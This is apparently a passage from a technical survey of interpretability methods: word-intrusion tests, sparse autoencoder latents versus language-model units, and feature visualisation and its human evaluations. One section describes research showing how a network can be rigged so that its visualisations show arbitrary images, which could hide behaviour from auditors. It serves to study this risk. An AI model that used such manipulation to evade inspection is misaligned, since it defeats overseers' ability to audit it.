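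### Picking the odd word out

When people write a description or give a rating, there is no correct answer to compare it with. The word-intrusion test provides one. The experimenter takes four words that rank highest on a component, adds an intruder that ranks low on it, shuffles them and asks a person to find the intruder. If the component has a recognisable theme, this should be easy. With five words, someone who guesses will be right one time in five. Here is an example from Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*:

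naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity

The intruder is "identity". People could easily spot a rare or peculiar word just because it was unusual, so the experimenters choose an intruder that ranks in the bottom half on this component but in the top tenth on another.

The test comes from *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), a paper by Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues on topic models, which describe each document in a collection as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Their version showed people five words from a topic and one intruder, so a random guess was right one time in six. Until then, researchers had mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. Chang and colleagues found that better prediction did not make the topics more readable, and that the models that predicted best sometimes had topics that people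 found harder to recognise. A developer therefore has to test readability on people instead of inferring it from predictive accuracy.

Faruqui and colleagues applied the test to word vectors. A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, called dimensions, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers computed sparse versions of four sets of dense word vectors, making each vector 10 or 20 times longer and more than 90 per cent zeros. Their method minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, much like an early SAE, but solves for each word's sparse list directly instead of training an encoder. Three judges answered 100 questions about the dense dimensions and 100 about the sparse ones. The questions covered the 25 dimensions from each set that varied most between words.

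The judges found the intruder 57 per cent of the time with dense vectors and 71 per cent with sparse ones. The paper's results table shows that these figures are accuracy, although its text describes them as agreement between the judges. Agreement rose from 70 to 77 per cent. Average performance over seven language tasks, such as classifying questions and reviews, also rose with the sparse vectors, from 71.0 to 75.2.

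Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues ran a larger test in *SPINE* (2017). They compared two popular sets of dense vectors, GloVe and word2vec, with sparse versions made by Faruqui's method and by their own, an autoencoder with 1,000 latents. They tested 300 dimensions for each method and each set of vectors. Three online workers answered every question, and the majority answer counted. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly and, in brackets, the percentage on which all three workers chose the same word.

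| Starting vectors | Dense | Sparse, Faruqui's method | Sparse, SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23 (22) | 28 (21) | 68 (47) |
| word2vec | 26 (18) | 42 (28) | 75 (48) |

On dense dimensions, workers scored barely better than chance. With 300 questions, random guessing would score between about 15 and 25 per cent 95 per cent of the time. But the workers were not guessing, because all three picked the same word on about a fifth of the questions, and random choices would match only 4 per cent of the time. They evidently saw the same pattern in five unrelated words, and it was usually the wrong pattern. Agreement between readers is therefore poor evidence that a component has a theme.

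The same method scored 71 per cent in Faruqui and colleagues' experiment and 28 to 42 per cent in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the dimensions with the highest variance, which probably have the clearest themes, while Subramanian and colleagues sampled dimensions at random. The two experiments also used different vectors, vocabularies and people. A word-intrusion score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score from the same experiment.

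Both sparse methods produce mostly zeros, so sparsity alone does not explain SPINE's lead. Subramanian and colleagues attribute it to how SPINE distributes the zeros. An L1 penalty has the same total whether one dimension is zero for every word or two dimensions are each zero for half the words. SPINE instead limits the average activation of each latent separately. A latent could satisfy that limit by being slightly active on every word, so SPINE also adds a penalty of z(1 − z) on each activation z, which lies between 0 and 1. This penalty is zero at both ends and highest in the middle, so it pushes the latent to be either on or off for each word. Some of the gap may also come from tuning, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE with an automatic measure of how coherent the top words are, which resembles the test itself, and ran Faruqui's method mostly at its recommended settings.

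In the paper's examples, one of the strongest GloVe dimensions for the word "internet" has the top words "nhl, writer, writers, drama, soccer". The strongest SPINE latents for "internet" have "windows, users, user, software, server" and "wireless, telephone, cellular, cable, broadband". For "remote", some latents concern villages or mountains and another has "button, buttons, click", so separate latents represent the word's two senses.

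As with topic models, a more readable model can perform worse. With 2,000 or more latents, SPINE became easier to read but did much worse on the language tasks. In the extreme case, every word could have its own latent, which would be trivial to name but would carry no information about how words are related.

The near-chance scores are for single dimensions. A person can still understand a whole dense vector by listing the word's nearest neighbours, which have similar meanings, as Subramanian and colleagues note. But listing neighbours doesn't help someone who needs to know why a decision layer gave a large weight to dimension 212.

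### Ratings of units and latents

Marks and colleagues carried the comparison over to language models, with ratings in place of intruders. Their readers were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, whom they recruited from a Slack channel. The readers saw dashboards for latents and for what the paper calls neurons. Some were random samples, and others were the 30 components with the largest estimated effect on a task. The average ratings, out of 100, were:

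| How the researchers chose the components | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

By this measure, random latents were only moderately clear, but those that influenced the classifier, which a developer investigating it would look at, were much clearer. Selecting neurons by their influence hardly improved their clarity. One influential neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly to any token containing a capital letter or a number. The researchers could not tell whether it was more related to gender or to profession, so they could not have decided whether to remove it.

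The raters judged how clear a component seemed, and they probably knew what SAEs are for. The shading may also have let them tell latents from neurons, since a latent is zero on most tokens and a neuron is not. The 45-point gap in the last row is too large for this to explain easily, but a more serious problem with the baseline emerged later.

### The wrong neurons

A layer of units in a transformer computes thousands of activations. The model multiplies them by a matrix of weights, which mixes them into a shorter list of numbers, and adds that list to the shared channel. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons with SAEs used the entries of the shorter list as "neurons". Marks and colleagues also counted entries of the shared channel and of the attention output as neurons.

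None of those are units in the sense used here. The rule that turns a unit's sum into its activation acts on one unit at a time, which makes training more likely to put something coherent into each. After the mixing, every entry is a blend of all the units, and the architecture doesn't favour any particular way of dividing up the blend, so the entries are unlikely to be readable. GloVe and word2vec have a similar weakness, because their training depends on dot products between whole vectors, which don't change if all the vectors rotate together.

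Arora and colleagues measured how much difference this makes on a task that Marks and colleagues had devised. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and has to prefer "does" to "do". The researchers rank the components by their estimated effect on this preference, keep the top ones, and fix all the others at their average activations. The score for the remaining circuit, called faithfulness, is

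(preference with the circuit only − preference with everything fixed) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything fixed)

so 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. In Pythia-70m, Marks and colleagues had needed fewer than 100 latents to get most of the performance and about 1,500 neurons to get half of it. This was one of the main arguments for SAEs.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of real unit activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the mixed outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of latents. They closed the rest of the gap by improving how they ranked components. The standard method estimates a component's effect by averaging the slope of the output over several intermediate activations, which is noisy in deep models. Their replacement holds the nonlinear parts of the network constant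 and computes one slope. With this method, about 200 units reached nearly perfect faithfulness.

Showing that a task depends on few units does not show that people can name them. The circuit for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas had 257 units. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

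### Ninety per cent with one main job

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disowned the best-known example of superposition and claimed that most units in language models can be read one by one. Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each unit's activation, called poles, separately because they can have different roles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense language model, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

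For comparison, Bricken and colleagues rated the units of their small model in 2023 on a scale up to 14, and the median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and modern models, and much of the remaining untidiness to units acquiring new meanings that grow out of old ones. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think the combination was arbitrary.

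Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion that appeared in November. Such a model divides the units of a layer into groups called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 expert units that processed each token in each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

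They then sorted each unit's strong activations into modes. Two activations belong to the same mode if similar earlier units caused them and similar later units used them. Most units had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the rest. Language-model agents then experimented on the units and wrote descriptions. Given only a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the unit from random text 95 per cent of the time. Replacing a unit's strong activations with the ones this model predicted repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the unit. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated units more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

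Distinguishing a passage from random text is an easy test, because random text rarely comes close to matching the description. The 73 per cent result is more impressive, because it depends on getting the activation right at each token and on the parts of the activation that the model uses. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a research programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what units output. In the cases they sampled, units added two unrelated concepts to the shared channel at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The "John" unit passes this test even though its inputs have little in common, because it adds the same thing in both contexts.

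### What the disagreement is about

The old figure, 1.7 per cent, and the new one, 90 per cent, are too far apart to be measurements of the same quantity. Part of the gap comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from three choices about how to measure.

A component's name depends partly on how weak an activation can be before it stops counting. Cammarata mentions a unit for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The unit has a single clear subject if only strong activations count, but a looser theme, or several, if weak ones are included. In the sets of units that Cammarata examined most closely, about 97 per cent were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted, though the samples were small. Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations by showing that the model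 loses little without the others, which is a better reason than convenience. However, they measure an average loss, and a weak activation that never matters on ordinary prose might matter in the rare case that a developer is trying to debug.

Models also differ in the share of their units they need on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent extra loss to 23 open models. In the dense Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its units on each token and the largest 21.5 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent in Goodfire's test. Goodfire's model needed 12 per cent when the count included a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left intact.

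A unit that responds to the same idiom in two languages could be counted as doing one job or two. Cammarata thinks the number matters little and the reason two things share a unit matters more. Tigges and colleagues avoid the question of meaning by defining a mode through the unit's connections, while Shone and Dunlap define unity by output. All three definitions are sensible, but they are looser than asking a person whether the top passages share a theme. The word-intrusion test and the ratings of Marks and colleagues in effect use this older definition, under which the "John" unit is polysemantic.

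Finally, some units looked incoherent because the labelling tools were poor. Cammarata examined the apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* unit and found that many came just before the word "boat". The tool had used only the preceding text, so it missed this pattern. A low score from a labelling tool is therefore an upper limit on how incoherent the unit is. The opposite error is also possible, since a capable agent that looks for long enough may find an explanation that connects almost any set of examples. The only protection against this is to test the explanation's predictions on new text.

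The choice of new text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results rest on, and proposed repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts with patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on attempts to make the model misbehave. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, and ordinary text rarely causes this. The post also suggests a demanding baseline, which is that people should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation of a component than from reading the prompt.

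### Why experts look cleaner

Units in mixture-of-experts models seem to be less polysemantic than units in dense ones. inneratom-ai found that the strongest activations of an expert's units fall on unusually few distinct tokens. But this holds only when the units are measured on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If an expert never receives poetry, this measurement would miss a unit that responds to both poetry and computer code.

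To see how much the router contributes in two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead. The units looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent clarity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand, and any reasonable sorting method would have a similar effect. The result may not hold for Goodfire's model, which inneratom-ai has not tested and whose router depends much less on what the token is. Cammarata, who counts jobs instead of distinct tokens, sees little difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models.

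Sorting tokens among experts helps people who read components, whatever the cause of the sorting. A unit never runs on the tokens that would make it confusing, so a name based on the tokens it does receive is adequate. Results from experts don't justify expecting units in a dense model to be equally clear.

### Whether a dense model can be read

The claim that dense models are unreadable combines the ideas that their individual components have no clear meaning and that too many components contribute to each output. Work from 2026 has seriously weakened the first idea. In large language models, most units probably have a main role that a person or an agent can describe, at least for strong activations on ordinary text. The exact percentage is uncertain. The 90 per cent estimate comes from an informal essay, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

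The second idea holds in a modified form. Most activations in these models are non-zero, but a minority of them is enough to keep the loss within the limit. The largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion weights, still needs about 286,000 units per token, 20 times as many as the smallest. Larger models need a smaller percentage of their units, but this still leaves more units for a person to read.

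Answering a specific question takes far fewer units. About 200 were enough for verb agreement because the circuit only had to reproduce one preference, with everything else fixed at its average. A developer with a specific question can therefore get a list of native units short enough to go through with automated labels, if not by hand. The list would be too long for a developer who wants to know everything the model did with a sentence.

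The names are good enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected units by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text without any training. The units generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

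SAEs therefore face a tougher baseline. In the ratings by Marks and colleagues, random latents beat random neurons by 20 points, but the comparison used the wrong neurons, a very small model, and dashboards from 2024. A fair repetition would use one current model and show people its latents, its actual units with both poles, and some random mixtures of units. All three would appear on identical dashboards that include the affected output words, and people wouldn't be told which was which. If the latents were still rated much clearer, that might justify the reconstruction error.

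## Seeing what an image component responds to

What a unit in an image network responds to is often hard to describe in words, so developers usually show pictures instead. They can search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most strongly (natural exemplars), or have a computer generate a picture that activates it (feature visualisation). In tests, people learned at least as much from the photographs, even though a photograph always contains things that the unit ignores.

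### Drawing a picture for a unit

The standard procedure comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. It changes the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. It starts with random noise, runs it through the network and records the unit's activation. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. It adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this 2,560 times. Since a unit has an activation at every position in the picture, the usual target is the average over all positions. To draw a whole class, Olah and colleagues prefer to maximise the class's score instead of its probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

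Without further constraints, this produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit very strongly. Nobody fully understands why. One cause is that some layers skip positions as they scan the picture, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To get a legible picture, developers add a regulariser, a term that penalises unnatural images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the objective as

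x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λ · R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is the penalty and λ sets its weight. Suppose a noisy pattern gives an activation of 10 and a penalty of 20, while a clean curve gives 6 and 5. With λ = 0.2, the noise wins by 6 to 5. With λ = 0.3, the curve wins by 4.5 to 4. The unit is the same in both cases, but someone looking at the result would describe it very differently.

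Every regulariser adds an assumption about pictures that doesn't come from the network. The simplest ones penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They assume that pictures are smooth, so they remove noise but also discourage real edges. Another method shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep the activation high. Olah and colleagues shift it by up to 16 pixels and rotate it by up to five degrees. This method assumes that exact alignment doesn't matter. An object is still the same object after a small shift, but the network may respond to it differently.

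The strongest regularisers restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. These images look the most realistic, but it is unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. If the picture shows a perfect beak, the unit may have responded to a yellow triangle and the generator supplied the rest.

Olah and colleagues also adjust the image as a sum of waves, ranging from broad to fine, instead of pixel by pixel. This changes which image the search reaches first, but not which image is best. They could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or acts as another regulariser.

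A single picture may also show only part of what a unit responds to. For one unit, the procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures, with an added term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, rewarding differences can also introduce irrelevant details.

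### Photographs as the baseline

The main argument for optimising a picture to activate a unit is that photographs mix what causes the activation with what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will be full of dogs' faces, and a reader can't tell from them whether the snout matters. An optimised picture should contain only what raises the activation. But photographs are the kind of input the network actually receives, and with them a developer can look at weaker activations as well as the strongest.

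Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used photographs as a baseline for synthetic images. For a unit of InceptionV1, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were synthetic in one condition and photographs in another. Participants then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, they thought activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

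In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to chance with no reference pictures. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. With a single strongly activating reference picture, accuracy was about 65 per cent for a synthetic image and 73 per cent for a photograph.

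In the second experiment, the researchers expected people who knew such networks or the visualisation technique to do better than people who did not, but they found no significant difference. The first experiment also compared random units with units hand-picked for being easy to interpret, because published visualisations tend to show the best cases. Accuracy was slightly higher for the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for either kind of picture. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage, but the published examples do not seem to have been wildly unrepresentative.

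Photographs may have an unfair advantage, since the test pictures are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that developers want to know how units behave on natural inputs, so this is the right test. That is reasonable, but people can choose the correct picture without knowing what causes the unit to respond. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who wrongly thinks it responds to snouts will still pick the picture of the dog over the picture of the bridge.

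### Covering part of a picture

The next experiment removed this shortcut. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference pictures for the unit and had to choose the copy that activated it more.

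This tests causal understanding because covering part of a picture is an intervention, and someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to predict how the covering changes it. Both copies come from the same photograph, so recognising the general type of scene doesn't help. Someone who thinks the dog unit responds to snouts will now wrongly choose the copy with the snout visible and the eyes covered. If synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do, they should help people more on this task.

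The table gives the accuracy of the online workers, 50 in each condition, and of two simple rules that the researchers applied without looking at any reference pictures.

| Reference pictures or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside one patch | 66–67% |
| No reference pictures | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
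| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63% |

People who saw synthetic images scored eight points higher than people who saw no pictures, and only five points higher than rules that use no information about the unit. Carelessness is unlikely to explain these small gains, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored just one to six points higher than the workers. Results varied widely between units, and people did better when the two squares had very different effects. The squares had a fixed size, so they could not always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered. Covering that part more precisely might reveal a difference between the kinds of picture that did not show up here.

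### Larger models and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine models and found none with units easier to interpret than those of InceptionV1, an older network. Larger networks have more units to divide among concepts, which might have made each unit clearer. The study gave the task with two photographs to more than 1,900 online workers and covered 767 units. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and they did better with photographs than with synthetic images for all nine.

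Those scores came from the easiest possible version of the task. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still very high. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units people understood best on the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best on the harder versions. This matters for debugging because an image the model gets wrong may not be one of the few that activate a unit most strongly.

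A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on using this task to compare models. The researchers suspected that people could find the right photograph by elimination, using the references that activate the unit weakly. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but participants were right 60.0 per cent of the time for the units of ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for those of a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. If those scores are measured from the control results instead of from 50 per cent, the transformer comes out ahead.

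*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates this task by replacing the participants with a program that rates how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph, the program takes the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The larger the difference between the two photographs' results, the higher the probability the program assigns to the right answer. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs.

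These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores of individual units. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The scores also predicted the results of a new experiment, in which 236 people found the highest-scoring units in two networks much easier than the lowest-scoring ones. Across over 70 million units in 835 models, scores tend to be lower for models that classify images more accurately.

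The program is told only which references go with high activations, and it compares pictures only by their appearance. Since this is enough to reproduce the human scores, people may also be matching pictures that look alike without forming any idea of what the unit detects. Scores in this task are probably best treated as a measure of how visually consistent a unit's top photographs are.

### A better way to draw

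The poor results for synthetic images might be due more to the 2017 method of drawing them than to the idea itself. Fel and colleagues noticed that on a modern vision transformer, this method produces images with far more fine detail than photographs have, no matter which transformations the developer adds. They propose magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) instead.

MACO also treats a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and lets the computer change only the phases:

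φ* = the phases φ that maximise the average of a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture, and the average is over τ, a random crop with added noise. There is no λ to choose, because the picture cannot have an unnatural amount of fine detail. This constraint is a modest assumption compared with using a generator trained on photographs. But Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on a cue that an image with natural magnitudes would not show well.

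They recruited 191 people for a version of the occlusion task and analysed the answers of 174, after excluding 17 who had done significantly worse than chance. Each participant saw pictures from the 2017 method, pictures from one of two versions of MACO, or no reference pictures. Both versions of MACO helped significantly and also beat the 2017 method, which did not help significantly. Compared with no pictures, the two versions multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2 and 2.5. Someone who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time would then be right about 75 or 79 per cent of the time.

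This is an improvement, and the drawing method was probably responsible for some of the earlier disappointing results. But the experiment did not include photographs, the baseline that had matched or beaten MACO's predecessor, so we don't know whether MACO does better than they do. It also tested only output-layer units, which stand for classes such as broccoli, peacock and computer mouse. A developer already knows what these units are supposed to detect and could simply tell people the class name. Pictures are needed for units in the middle of a network, which have no such names.

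### Pictures that mislead

All these experiments used networks that nobody had tampered with. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show anything. One of their methods starts with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, including the noise from which a visualisation starts. Three further units then compute

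B = max(0, D − k · E)

C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the large subtraction switches B off and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is off and A equals D. The result is a feather detector whose visualisation is a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 lowered its accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, and with a small change the researchers could make a unit's visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*.

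A second way to manipulate visualisations needs no classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce, then control the visualisation. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something from an outside auditor who relied on visualisations.

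Developers who inspect their own networks have less reason to fear sabotage, but Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated a visualisation for each class and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, a visualisation of "cat" and a photograph of a cat caused activations about as different as those caused by photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

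Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because a drawing can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. Differences in the middle layers are more concerning, because those layers supposedly detect parts of objects. The drawing activates the final unit, but the network processes it in a largely different way from photographs, so it is weak evidence of how the network recognises a real cat. The test covers one drawing method and one layer of one network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the test as a check for new methods, but a method that passes could still be unreliable.

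### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better visualisation method could offer a guarantee. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1. They suppose that a perfect visualisation gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. The user then applies some rule to predict f for other images.

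A user who always predicts the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with exactly the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds even if the user knows that the function is a neural network, including a trained one, or that it never decreases as any pixel gets brighter. In all these cases, the user can't be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

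An image with a single pixel shows why. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when the pixel is black, 1 when it is white, and never falls as the pixel gets brighter. One such unit might stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white, while another jumps to nearly 1 once the pixel is slightly lighter than black. Their visualisations are identical, but their activations for a mid-grey pixel are almost 0 and almost 1. Any prediction the user makes for grey will therefore be off by about half the range or more for at least one of them. The guarantee holds only under very strong assumptions, such as the user knowing that the activation rises linearly with the pixel's brightness.

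The theorem is consistent with the experiments, in which people did better than chance with synthetic images. It concerns the worst unit and the worst image, while the experiments measured average accuracy on units that came from ordinary training, which are a tiny and fairly regular part of all possible functions. People also assume that a unit will respond to things that look like its picture, which the theorem does not assume. They are often right, especially for the extreme photographs in the easy task, but nothing guarantees it for a particular unit. Accuracy fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile, which suggests that the assumption is not reliable for much less extreme photographs.

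The same reasoning applies to photographs, because any finite set of examples leaves the function unknown everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated natural exemplars too. Photographs have a practical advantage because the new images a developer cares about usually resemble them. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods, including photographs, to test them. Even in their original role, visualisations need support from those other methods when someone uses them to explain a misclassified image.

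### Patches of real images

Recent work on SAEs for image models relies mainly on photographs. *Concept-SAE* (2025) describes the usual practice as selecting images that strongly activate a latent and inferring its meaning from maps of where it is active. For example, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and compute activations for each. They show each latent as a set of photographs with the most active patches highlighted, much as a dashboard for a language model highlights tokens. They avoid synthetic images because these can be unrealistic or misleading, and because generating one does not test whether the pattern affects the model's output.

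In CLIP, a model that learned from images with captions, one latent responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. Researchers looked for a similar Brazil latent in DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. Someone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would have misnamed it, so it is important to look at the strongest examples from a broad dataset as well as examples chosen to fit an idea.

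Stevens and colleagues test their interpretations by changing the latents. They encode a patch's activations, record the SAE's reconstruction error, alter one latent, decode the result and add the error back. If they altered nothing, this would return the original activations exactly, so any change in the output comes from the altered latent. Changing latents for a bird's markings changed the species a classifier predicted, and suppressing the latent for sand changed how a model labelled the sand in a scene while preserving its labels for the rest.

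Highlighting patches narrows down where to look, but correlated evidence remains a problem. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) raises this objection to labels based on the images that activate a latent most strongly. It proposes generating explanations by steering the latent inside the vision model instead.

Colin and colleagues ran the most substantial human test. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and selected the latents that mattered most for classifying a varied set of images. The 377 participants in the analysis saw a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the latent was active in them. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph, and others described the latent in their own words. Participants could not do either task by eliminating wrong answers. In the table, a location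 score of 50 means that the participant clicked on a spot with average activation, and 100 means that they clicked on the strongest spot. Agreement is the similarity between people's descriptions, and confidence runs from 1 to 5.

| Model | Learned from | Location | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
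| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could locate the latents of every model fairly well. They did best with ViT-B, an older type of model about the same size as the four at the bottom of the table. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict how readable its latents were, but latents active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to read. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its latents worst and agreed on them least, so judging a component by how clear it feels can be misleading.

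These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for units, because the task is different. A person who always clicked on the main object would probably score above 50 too, just as the simple rules beat chance in the occlusion task. Everyone saw the synthetic picture, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Most SAEs for images have not been tested with people. Researchers often report only reconstruction error, sparsity or other computed metrics. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the standard measures correlated neither with one another nor with a simulation score that they had checked in a user survey. They consider the existing evidence inconclusive on whether latents are easier to interpret than units. For image models, that comparison still needs an experiment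 in which people do the same task with latents and with units, with photographs as the references.

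## Checking that a component does what its label says

A label usually rests on the few examples that activate a component most strongly, so it can be wrong about everything else the component does. A developer can test the label by looking at weaker examples and missed cases, comparing the component with a random control, retraining the SAE to see whether the component comes back, and changing the component's activation to see whether the output changes. This order makes sense because reading weaker examples takes minutes and shows which inputs to use when changing the activation later.

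### Weaker examples and missed cases

Suppose a latent is labeled "insults", and the ten examples that activate it most strongly are all insults. A developer runs the model on 1,000 comments, marks the insults by hand and sorts the comments by the latent's activation.

| Activation | Comments | Insults among them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 8 | 7 |
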